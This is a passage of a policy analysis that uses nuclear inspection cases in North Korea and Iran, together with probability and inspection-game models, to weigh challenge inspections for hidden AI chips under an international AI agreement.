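In August 1998, press reports revealed that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Satellites had watched crews dig tunnels and pour concrete. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* adds that the builders belonged to the military unit that had built the country's main nuclear complex. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni*, the excavation was large enough for a 200-megawatt reactor.

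No inspectorate had the right to enter, so the United States and North Korea negotiated. NTI reports that North Korea first described the site as a food store and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. On 16 March 1999 it agreed to an American visit in May and further visits afterward. In a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999), Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States had rejected demands for compensation and would start a farming project as a step toward better relations. But North Korea also received about 600,000 tons of food aid. Representative Benjamin Gilman told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the deal "smacks of" trading food for access and would encourage other states to charge for proving they had kept their promises.

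The team entered on 20 May, about nine months after the suspicion became public, and spent three days at the site. Its members walked through the tunnels repeatedly, measured them and filmed them. The official account, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), praised North Korea's "good cooperation" and reported no attempt to conceal any part of the complex.

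Wit (2019), who led the team, gives a different account in *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea*. The team was dominated by intelligence analysts traveling on brand-new diplomatic passports, which a North Korean escort noticed at once. The hosts suspected that a laser for measuring tunnels was a spying device, and talks on the ground rules nearly collapsed. One night soldiers heard beeping from the team's equipment locker and accused the Americans of hiding a transmitter, but the cause was a battery that had run down.

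On the last day, soldiers caught an analyst sketching wooden barracks, which the rules had put off limits. They held the team in a conference room for hours, with armed men at the windows. Officials from North Korea's Foreign Ministry, who had escorted the team throughout, helped Wit negotiate a way out. The Americans left all their notebooks behind but kept the videotapes and other records they needed. The host observers had rescued the inspection, though the team lost some of its evidence. The official report left the episode out, so its readers could not consider it when judging how freely the inspectors had worked.

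Before the trip, analysts who believed the site was nuclear had shown Wit's team a plastic model of the mountain with a reactor inside. The team found tunnels that were almost entirely bare rock and saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The US government concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant and was unsuitable for a reactor in its current form, though North Korea could rebuild it for nuclear use. A second team found the complex still unfinished and empty in May 2000, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

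The Arms Control Association noted that some people asked at the time whether North Korea had moved things out before the visit. The bare rock is fairly good evidence that it had not. A crew can remove a reactor's parts in nine months, but it would struggle to make a finished reactor hall look like an unfinished tunnel. If a warehouse had a small electrical supply and no sign of cooling pipes, that would be similarly good evidence that no large cluster of chips had ever run there.

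The inspectors were apparently right about Kumchang-ri. A defector claimed that the tunnels vented fumes from a uranium mill about 30 kilometers away, but the claim is unconfirmed, and that seems a long way to pipe exhaust. The inspectors' findings didn't show what the government was doing elsewhere. Albright and Faragasso later identified a probable test site for nuclear weapon explosives only a kilometer from the tunnels, visible in satellite images from 2010 onward, in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a uranium enrichment plant at its main nuclear complex.

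### Uranium particles in Iran

Iran provides the best evidence that inspectors can learn something from a site after the host has cleaned it. Handling uranium leaves microscopic particles on walls, floors and machines. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles, which can show whether the uranium is enriched and by how much.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors came to suspect that Iran had tested centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran gave them limited access to the workshop in early 2003 but did not allow sampling until August, after substantially renovating it. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with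 nuclear material.

Some of the particles were highly enriched uranium, which might have meant that Iran had made material close to weapons grade. Further analysis supported Iran's explanation that most of these particles had arrived on secondhand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. Particles show that material was present on a surface, but their origin can remain in dispute for years.

Cleaning a site before an inspection can also hide evidence. In 2004 inspectors took samples at Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran where Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil. They found no nuclear material but warned that the demolition would have made any that was there very hard to detect.

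### Parchin and the question of who holds the cloth

The IAEA suspected that a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, had once contained a large steel chamber for testing the kind of explosives that set off a nuclear bomb. Inspectors had visited other buildings at Parchin in 2005. They asked to visit this one in early 2012, and Iran refused for more than three and a half years. During that time, satellite images showed crews altering the building, demolishing others nearby, removing soil and laying asphalt.

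Iranian technicians finally took samples in September 2015, under a separate arrangement made alongside the nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. They wiped surfaces at agreed points while the IAEA watched by camera, with no inspector in the room. Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, visited the building afterward and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation.

Critics said a suspect should not collect the evidence. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, said he could not recall this happening before. Amano replied that the agency had controlled the process and could vouch for the samples. Both positions have merit. Wiping a surface requires little skill, a camera can show where the cloth goes, and the chemical weapons rules also let host staff take samples. But under those rules, inspectors are beside the staff. An inspector in the room can notice a fresh patch of paint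 outside the camera's view and ask for another sample.

Laboratories found two particles in the samples that appeared to be processed uranium, too few to prove that anyone had used nuclear material there. In December 2015 the IAEA rejected Iran's explanation that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, and said that work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. In 2018 Israel stole an archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and published photographs from it appear to show the explosives chamber in the building. Iran's control over the cloths probably harmed the inspection less than the years of delay did.

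A similar arrangement would be much less reliable for counting chips. At Parchin, the agency's laboratories produced the decisive evidence later by analyzing material that Iran could not easily have known how to clean. If inspectors counted chips by camera, they would have almost no evidence except the footage, and a host could film one hall while keeping its servers in another.

### An emptied warehouse and two more locations

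In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Inspectors began taking samples there in February 2019. Satellite images indicated that Iran had removed containers in the meantime, but the samples contained particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. The IAEA later concluded that workers had taken some containers away intact, and it did not know where those containers had gone.

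Turquzabad is perhaps the closest precedent for the warehouse with the 10,000 chips. Iran was accused of hiding nuclear material in an ordinary-looking building there, emptied it and then let inspectors in. The inspectors' swipe samples picked up particles that showed what had been in the warehouse but not where it went. If the containers had held servers, the samples would have picked up nothing useful.

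In January 2020 inspectors asked for access to two other locations, partly because of the stolen archive. Iran refused, objecting that the questions rested on material from a hostile intelligence service. The IAEA's board called on Iran in June to cooperate, and Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, visited Tehran in August. Iran then let inspectors take samples at the first location around the end of that month and at the second in September. Samples from both contained uranium particles, even though Iran had demolished most of the buildings at one of them about sixteen years earlier, in 2003 and 2004. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that some of the undeclared locations had belonged to a secret, organized nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s.

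### Inspectors' access since the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. Inspectors have not been inside the bombed plants since. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. In November, Grossi said inspectors had visited, with advance notice, almost all the facilities the strikes had spared, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. But Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement at the damaged sites, and declared it terminated after the IAEA's board passed a resolution critical of Iran.

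The agency used satellite images instead. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* describes images of regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex near Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran after Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group.

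Inspectors returned in September 2026, but only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency encouraged Iran in a 13 November report to let inspectors back in gradually, and said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Two days later Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions.

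Gharibabadi also suggested that the agency wanted access so that somebody could judge how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iraq made a similar complaint about UNSCOM. The suggestion is hard to dismiss entirely, because an honest report on which tunnels had collapsed would help anyone planning another attack, even if no inspector meant it to.

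The IAEA's largest unanswered question concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which could supply up to ten bombs if enriched further. The agency normally checks such material every month but lost track of it well over a year ago. Like a stock of chips, the uranium is valuable and compact enough for a few trucks to carry. Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without telling inspectors exactly where it is, according to a joint statement that the UK government published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

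### How the cases compare

| Case | Time before entry | Who took samples or measurements | Outside intelligence | Pressure on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's presidential sites, 1998 | 31 days after the agreement | Inspectors | Aerial and satellite images | Sanctions and threatened air strikes |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Often minutes | Inspectors | Tips from several governments, mostly wrong | Threatened invasion |
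| North Korea's waste sites, 1993 | No entry after the formal request | Nobody | Satellite images of a hidden floor | Referral to the Security Council |
| Kumchang-ri, 1999 | About nine months after press reports | American visitors | Satellite images, misread | Food and better relations |
| Kalaye Electric, 2003 | About six months until sampling | Inspectors | Disclosures by an exile group | Threatened referral |
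| Parchin, 2015 | More than three and a half years | Iranian technicians, on camera | Satellite images and intelligence files | Relief from sanctions |
| Two Iranian locations, 2020 | Seven to eight months | Inspectors | The archive Israel stole | A critical board resolution |
| Iran's bombed sites, since 2025 | No entry after 17 months | Nobody | Satellite images | War and sanctions |

The cases in the table are famous disputes, not a random sample of inspections, so they don't show how often inspectors succeed. In these cases, entry usually took months when the terms of access were still in dispute. Inspectors in Iraq in 2002, by contrast, already had clear rights, and an army was ready to enforce them.

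Delayed entry did not always ruin a nuclear inspection. Sampling still found evidence against Iran six months after the first request at Kalaye, and many years after the activity at the locations sampled in 2020. The evidence at Parchin was much thinner, probably because Iran had had time to alter the building. Delay did more damage when inspectors were looking for documents or for an object that might have been removed.

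Outside intelligence was good at finding structures but often didn't show what they were for. The pictures of the hidden floor in North Korea were accurate. The tunnels at Kumchang-ri also existed, but American analysts wrongly concluded that only a reactor could explain them. A requesting state could make the same mistake with a building that has a large power supply and tall cooling towers. It should treat these features as reasons to look inside, and give the inspectors the images without telling them what to conclude.

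A host needs to believe that admitting inspectors will leave it better off than refusing them. Iraq admitted inspectors quickly when it hoped to avoid an invasion, and North Korea when it expected food and better relations. After the bombing, Iran had less to gain from inspectors and more reason to fear what they might report. Pressure got inspectors into some sites, but more pressure would not necessarily have got them into the others.

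### What a cleaned compute site would lack

Judging by the three records, nuclear inspectors seem able to tolerate more delay than chip inspectors could, because chips leave no residue. If the host removed the servers and cleaned the hall, laboratory analysis of the remaining dust could not show whether the machines had trained a model.

Blix told the Security Council that plutonium programs are hard to hide because they produce so much waste. Several kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, so five kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, would leave about 1,000. Inspectors at a suspected compute site could likewise look for transformers and pipes, which may still be there after the servers have been removed.

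Power and cooling equipment is weaker evidence than plutonium waste for two reasons. First, plutonium waste is strong evidence of one particular activity, while a chiller could have served a cold store. Second, waste builds up with every kilogram produced, so inspectors can use the amount to estimate roughly how much plutonium there should be. A power supply looks much the same after one day of training as after a year. The nearest equivalent to accumulated waste is the total on the electricity meter. Ten megawatts for 30 days is 7,200 megawatt-hours, which a power company would normally have billed to somebody. But people can alter meter readings, whereas North Korea could not alter the rate at which its plutonium decayed.

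Even those traces exist only if the chips were running. A state might store 10,000 chips in crates for future use, which could violate a ban on undeclared chips without any cooling plant or unusual power use. Inspectors who arrived after the crates had gone would find an ordinary warehouse with an ordinary electricity supply. Iran's containers at Turquzabad were also in storage, but uranium particles let inspectors confirm that nuclear material had been there.

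The trained model is no easier to trace. An operator can copy it to another country and erase the original, leaving no sign of the copy in the building. Machines that remain on site could reveal something of their past, because some chips count certain memory errors and any drives left behind might hold old logs. But an operator with days to prepare would probably take the drives first.

Of the arrangements in the table, only the access Iraq gave in 2002 and 2003 was quick enough that inspectors would have a good chance of finding chips before they were moved. Iraq was a defeated and isolated country that expected an invasion. Neither the United States nor China could put the other under that kind of pressure, and each would get further by offering something in return for access than by using force. In that respect, a dispute between them would be more like Kumchang-ri, where two governments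 bargained over a single site. The bargaining took months because they hadn't agreed on terms of entry before the suspicion arose.

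## What a clean, disputed or refused inspection proves

Suppose the two governments had agreed on the terms of entry in advance, and inspectors searched the warehouse and found no AI chips. The requesting state should then be less suspicious. How much less depends on its initial suspicion and on how likely the inspectors were to find chips if any were there. Both can be written as probabilities, but nobody has measured either for a compute site, so the inputs used here are illustrative.

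### How far suspicion should fall

Let p be the suspicion before the visit and d the chance that the inspectors would find a real violation. After a clean inspection:

remaining suspicion = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 suspected buildings hold chips, so p is 20 percent. If d is 90 percent, inspectors find the chips in 180 buildings and miss 20. They report 820 buildings as clean, and about 2 percent of those hold chips. If d is only 44 percent, they miss 112 and report 912 buildings as clean, so about 12 percent of the buildings reported clean hold chips.

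| Suspicion before the visit | After a clean inspection with d = 44% | After a clean inspection with d = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 36% | 9% |
| 80% | 69% | 29% |

If a very good inspection finds no violation, a government that was 80 percent sure of one beforehand still has reason to worry, while one that put the chance at 5 percent can consider the matter closed. The game theorist Barry O'Neill points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991) that neither would be irrational, since their earlier beliefs may rest on real experience of the other side. This may explain some of the disbelief that met the inspectors in Iraq.

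American intelligence agencies once graded treaty monitoring only by d, the chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill cites Defense Secretary Harold Brown, who said in 1979 that a 90 to 100 percent chance of detection counted as high confidence and 10 to 50 percent as low. O'Neill objects to using any single number, because an inspectorate that reported a violation at every site would score 100 percent. The formula above assumes that inspectors never report chips that aren't there, which is reasonable when they have opened the servers but less so when they must interpret an empty hall.

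### Where the chance of detection comes from

Suppose the suspected site is an industrial park with 40 buildings, two of which hold chips, and the inspectors may enter 10 that they pick at random. The chance that they pick neither of the two is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56 percent, so d is about 44 percent. This assumes they always recognize chips in a building they enter.

Suppose the host may also withhold any two buildings on grounds of national security. A guilty host will withhold the two with the chips, and d falls to zero. However carefully the inspectors search their 10 buildings, suspicion should stay at 20 percent. The mathematician Melvin Dresher warned of this type of problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), noting that the inspected side may tamper with the collection from which inspectors draw their sample.

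The host could keep its right to withhold buildings, provided it offered other evidence about them. If a power reading had a 70 percent chance of exposing chips in a withheld building, d would be 70 percent for a host that hid its chips there, and a clean result would lower suspicion to 7 percent. Inspectors would then be more likely to detect chips hidden in the two closed buildings than in the 38 open ones.

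Even a thorough search covers only the site inspected. Suppose the requesting state thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a covert site somewhere in the country, and assigns half of that probability to this warehouse. A clean inspection with d at 90 percent lowers suspicion of the warehouse from 10 to about 1 percent, but suspicion of the country falls only to 12 percent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers, partly because such sites may be hard to detect. Good chip records would help because they provide evidence about the whole country.

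### Repeated visits

If inspectors make three visits to the industrial park and draw 10 buildings afresh each time, d rises from 44 to 83 percent and three clean results lower suspicion to about 4 percent. Skipping buildings they have already seen would raise d to 94 percent, but only if nobody moved the chips into one of those buildings between visits. The inspectors would need seals or cameras to rule that out.

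Those figures apply only if each visit is an independent chance to find the chips. If the host withholds the same two buildings every time, 30 visits provide no more evidence than one.

The requesting state usually won't know whether such an obstacle exists. It might see an even chance that a guilty host has a hiding place these inspectors would never find, such as a basement behind a false wall. In that case, the first clean visit would lower its suspicion from 20 to 16 percent, and the third would bring it to 13. More visits could never bring it below 11 percent, because there could still be a hidden basement. A single visit using a different method, such as tracing the power cables underground, could lower suspicion more than another 10 walks through the same rooms. A host that wanted to look open with little risk would therefore offer many repetitions of an inspection it had already passed.

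### What a refusal reveals

A refusal is also evidence. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hosts, each has a 20 percent chance of being a violator. If violators refuse entry 90 percent of the time and innocent hosts 30 percent, 180 violators and 240 innocent hosts would refuse. A refusal should therefore raise suspicion of a host from 20 percent to 180 out of 420, or about 43 percent, but most of the hosts that refused would still be innocent.

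An innocent state can have several reasons to refuse, so the 30 percent may be reasonable even if it looks high. The state may keep intelligence servers in the building, or want to hide how weak it is, as Britain did in the 1930s. It may fear that the visitors will pass on information useful for an air strike. It may also believe that giving in to a flimsy accusation will invite more, or that voters will see the visit as a humiliation.

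With the same figures, a host's agreement to an inspection lowers suspicion to about 3 percent before anyone enters, because only 20 violators would agree, compared with 560 innocent states. But a slow timetable makes both agreement and refusal less informative, because a violator with 120 hours to clear the building may as well agree. If violators then refused only 40 percent of the time, a refusal would raise suspicion to just 25 percent and agreement would lower it only to 18 percent. The inspections that did take place would also find less, since the violators who agreed would be those most confident of passing.

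A duty to offer other proof, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, makes a complete refusal stronger evidence of a violation. An honest intelligence agency that can't admit visitors to its server room might accept a power reading and a look inside a few covered cabinets. A violator would find those almost as dangerous as entry. If only 5 percent of innocent states refused both entry and every alternative, compared with 80 percent of violators, a complete refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 20 to 80 percent. But if the alternatives also expose an innocent host's secrets, it will refuse them too, and a complete refusal will again be ambiguous.

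Turning away the requesting state's observer is much weaker evidence of a violation, because an innocent host may also have good reason to keep a rival's official out of the building. If half of innocent hosts and 60 percent of violators would refuse the observer, a refusal raises the probability of a violation only from 20 to 23 percent.

The refusal itself would also break the law. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges every member to permit a challenge inspection, so a state that kept the inspectors out would be in breach even if the building were empty. An AI agreement could likewise penalize refusal without any finding that the site held chips. The penalty would affect the host's decision, since an innocent state with a minor secret would have less reason to accept it than a violator with 10,000 chips.

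### Deterrence without certain detection

The prospect of an inspection can change what a state does even if no inspector arrives. Researchers study this with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector checks whether someone is keeping a rule they may gain by breaking. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behavior, and traces the field to about 1961, when it focused on a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the subject as an extension of statistical testing. The extension matters because a violator, unlike a faulty machine part, tries to avoid detection.

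In the simplest case, the host gains 10 from a secret training run if it goes undiscovered and loses 30 if it is discovered. The host loses on average once the chance of discovery passes 25 percent, because 0.25 × 30 equals 0.75 × 10. If an inspection has a 50 percent chance of taking place in time and then a 60 percent chance of finding the chips, the overall chance of discovery is 30 percent. That is enough to deter this host, even though it would probably get away with cheating.

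That result depends on the penalty. If the host thinks other governments would carry out their threat only half the time, the expected penalty for discovery drops to 15, and the chance of discovery needed to deter the host rises to 40 percent. The same inspections would no longer be enough. The United States and China could each reasonably doubt that anyone would punish them heavily, so better inspections alone might not deter them.

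Inspectors also have to discover a violation early enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models cases with a "critical time", the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. The example site needs about 29 days to pass the European threshold. One visit on a random day of the year has an 8 percent chance of falling within those 29 days, and less than a 1 percent chance of falling within a banned run that takes three days. A single visit is more likely to catch a violation of a ban on undeclared chips, because the chips violate it every day they are on site. However, if the host has already finished the run and copied the model elsewhere, inspectors who find the chips can support a penalty but can't undo the gain.

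A quota creates another problem, because the host can count the visits. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends a model by Dresher in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for a year divided into halves, and the host would lose three times as much if caught cheating as it would gain if it succeeded. If the inspector always waited for the second half, the host would cheat in the first. The inspector's best policy is to inspect in the first half with 20 percent probability and otherwise save the visit for the second.

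A host that cheats in the first half then has an 80 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 percent chance of losing 3, for an average gain of 0.2, or a fifth of the prize. A host that waits can cheat safely only if the inspector has already used the visit, so its average gain is also 0.2. If the penalty were nine times the prize, the average gain would fall to an eleventh of the prize. A larger penalty would reduce it further, but never to zero.

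Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit to the random schedule in advance, the host will obey the rules for as long as inspections remain. If the penalty is proportional to the prize, the best schedule doesn't depend on whether the host has already cheated unnoticed, so the inspector doesn't need to know. The host's remaining opportunity to cheat comes after the last visit. Negotiators of an AI agreement could let the requesting state borrow visits from the next year's quota, so that a host could never be certain it had seen the last one.

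An inspectorate with limited staff also has to decide how to divide them between states. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers two states that an inspector wants to deter. If each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should concentrate all the effort on one state chosen at random. If each adds less, the inspector should spread the effort over both. A challenge inspection is probably closer to the first case, at least for small teams, because half a team could watch only half the gates of a warehouse and trucks could leave through the other gates.

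Some officials and analysts have worried that the right to demand a chemical challenge inspection will stop deterring anyone if no state ever uses it. In the model's terms, a host that has never seen a request will lower its estimate of the chance of an inspection. An agreement with routine yearly challenges would avoid this, since hosts would regularly see inspectors arrive.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

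Inspectors may find no chips in the warehouse but still see something suspicious, such as an empty hall with a 10 MW power supply and dense fiber-optic cabling. If such a hall is nine times as likely at a site that broke the agreement as at one that didn't, finding it multiplies the odds of a violation by nine. A 20 percent probability of a violation (odds of 1 to 4) would rise to 69 percent (9 to 4).

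O'Neill argues that a better verification system can leave its user less sure what to conclude. The other side knows that the system has improved and is less likely to cheat, so suspicious evidence is more likely to have an innocent explanation. For this reason, O'Neill thinks Reagan administration officials had the wrong goal in the 1980s when they wanted verification that would leave as little ambiguity as possible.

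For example, suppose tougher inspection rules lowered the suspicion before a visit from 20 to 5 percent, and better instruments made finding the hall 12 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one. Finding the same hall would then raise suspicion to only 39 percent, which is closer to 50 percent than the earlier 69 percent. The requesting state would be less certain but better off, because violations would be rarer. A government that judged an inspection system by how decisive its findings were might therefore abandon a good one.

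How much suspicion justifies an accusation depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a false accusation would harm a government three times as much as ignoring a real violation, the government should accuse only when it thinks a violation is more than 75 percent likely. If ignoring a violation would do four times as much harm as a false accusation, the threshold falls to 20 percent. At 69 percent, the first government should not accuse and the second should, even if they agree on every fact about the hall. Some disputes after an inspection will be about risk, and more measurements won't settle them.

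### Who writes the findings and who judges them

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base, and it goes to the requesting state, the host and the Executive Council. The final report is due 30 days after the inspection. If the host had moved 10,000 chips and plugged them in elsewhere, they would need about that long to pass the European threshold, so an AI agreement would have to let governments act on the preliminary report.

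The inspectors report facts, and the Council decides whether those facts amount to non-compliance. The decision is easy when the inspectors find undeclared chips, because the Council has little to judge except whether the host has an excuse, such as an honest mistake in its declaration. It is much harder when the host admits having the chips and the dispute is about what they computed.

The requesting state and the host may both take part in the Council's review, though they are excluded from the earlier vote on whether to stop an inspection. The Council can recommend measures to the conference of all members only if two-thirds of its own 41 members, or 28, vote in favor, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. FDD (2021), a hawkish American think tank, classified 38 of the organization's 193 members as frequent abstainers and 27 as adverse voters, including US adversaries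 and states that side with Russia.

Syria's case shows how slowly penalties can follow a violation. In 2020 an OPCW investigation team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in late March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organization's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council took up the finding that July. HSToday reported that the Council's decision expressed deep concern that Syria had not cooperated with the investigators or given them access. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed. The full membership suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks.

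The Council reached a finding without a challenge inspection or Syria's help, so keeping investigators out did not protect Syria from blame. The investigators required only reasonable grounds for their conclusions, rather than proof. An AI agreement would also need to state its standard of evidence, because inspectors who had to be certain would almost never report a violation at an emptied site.

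The United States and Russia separated facts from judgment differently under New START. *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, explains that personnel from both sides certified the inspectors' measurements, which then went into the inspection report. If questions about an object or building remained, the host had to photograph it on request, and each side kept a copy of the photograph with its report. Each government then drew its own conclusion about compliance. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) explains that the US government had to certify to two Senate committees every year that Russia was complying, or explain in detail how it wasn't.

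Both governments would thus have the same record, but inspectors could not make public what they had learned unless both governments agreed, so outsiders couldn't check either one's conclusion against the record. If Washington and Beijing followed this model and then disagreed about a warehouse, their allies would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the photographs.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also leaves much of the judgment to individual states. It supports independent American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, on the grounds that parties with so little trust in each other must be able to check to their own satisfaction. Either country could also veto a formal finding against itself, so a joint inspection under the draft would mainly give the two governments better evidence for their separate decisions.

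### When the observers disagree

Inspectors can settle some disagreements on site, for example if the host agrees to lift the cover from a disputed cabinet. They should settle as many as possible before they leave, because nobody will be able to recreate the scene afterward.

For the disputes that remain, a useful report would describe the object, give both observers' versions and attach a photograph. A general statement that "the observers could not agree" would be much less useful. A dispute over one cabinet can involve perhaps 30 or 40 chips, while one over a locked hall could involve all 10,000. Readers need to know what was disputed to estimate what the inspectors might have missed.

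The same applies to a clean report that nobody disputes. If it records only that the inspectors entered 10 buildings and found no chips, a reader can't tell whether d was 44 percent or zero, because that depends on who chose the 10 buildings and whether the host withheld any others. The inspectors' account of their access, which the chemical rules require, is therefore as important as the finding.

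### The host's signature

A host observer's signature on the inspectors' count would make the count even harder for the host to deny. A signature is the strongest evidence when it goes against the interests of the signer's government. Host officials would gladly sign a report that found no chips, whether or not the host was guilty, so their signatures would add almost nothing to it. The signature of the requesting state's observer would add much more, because that observer would have had a reason to object.

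The host's signature becomes a problem if the report can't be released without it, because the host could then block unfavorable findings. A guilty host would refuse to sign, or would offer to sign if the inspectors changed "10,000 AI chips" to "computer equipment of undetermined purpose". Inspectors who had to leave soon and had no other way to publish might accept.

Suppose inspectors find 90 percent of violations, but hosts block or weaken two-thirds of those findings, and outsiders can't tell the result from a clean report. The chance that a violation becomes known falls to 30 percent. A report showing no violation would then lower suspicion from 20 percent to only 15 percent, rather than to the 2 percent it would reach without interference. Honest hosts would also suffer, because their clean reports would be no more convincing than anyone else's.

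The chemical weapons rules keep most of the benefit without the veto, because the host countersigns only to acknowledge the preliminary findings. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, its officials and the plant's staff review these findings in routine inspections before the team leader and the authority's representative sign. This review can catch honest errors, such as a misread label, but it also gives the host a chance to press for changes in wording while the team is still on its territory.

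An AI agreement could limit that argument by asking the host observer to sign separately for the number of servers opened, the serial numbers, the rooms entered and the rooms withheld. An observer who accepted the count but disputed the type of chip could then sign for the count and write an objection beside the chip type. The inspectors would send the report by a fixed deadline whether or not anyone had signed, and would record any refusal. The host could still refuse to sign anything, but it could no longer keep the count from the other governments.
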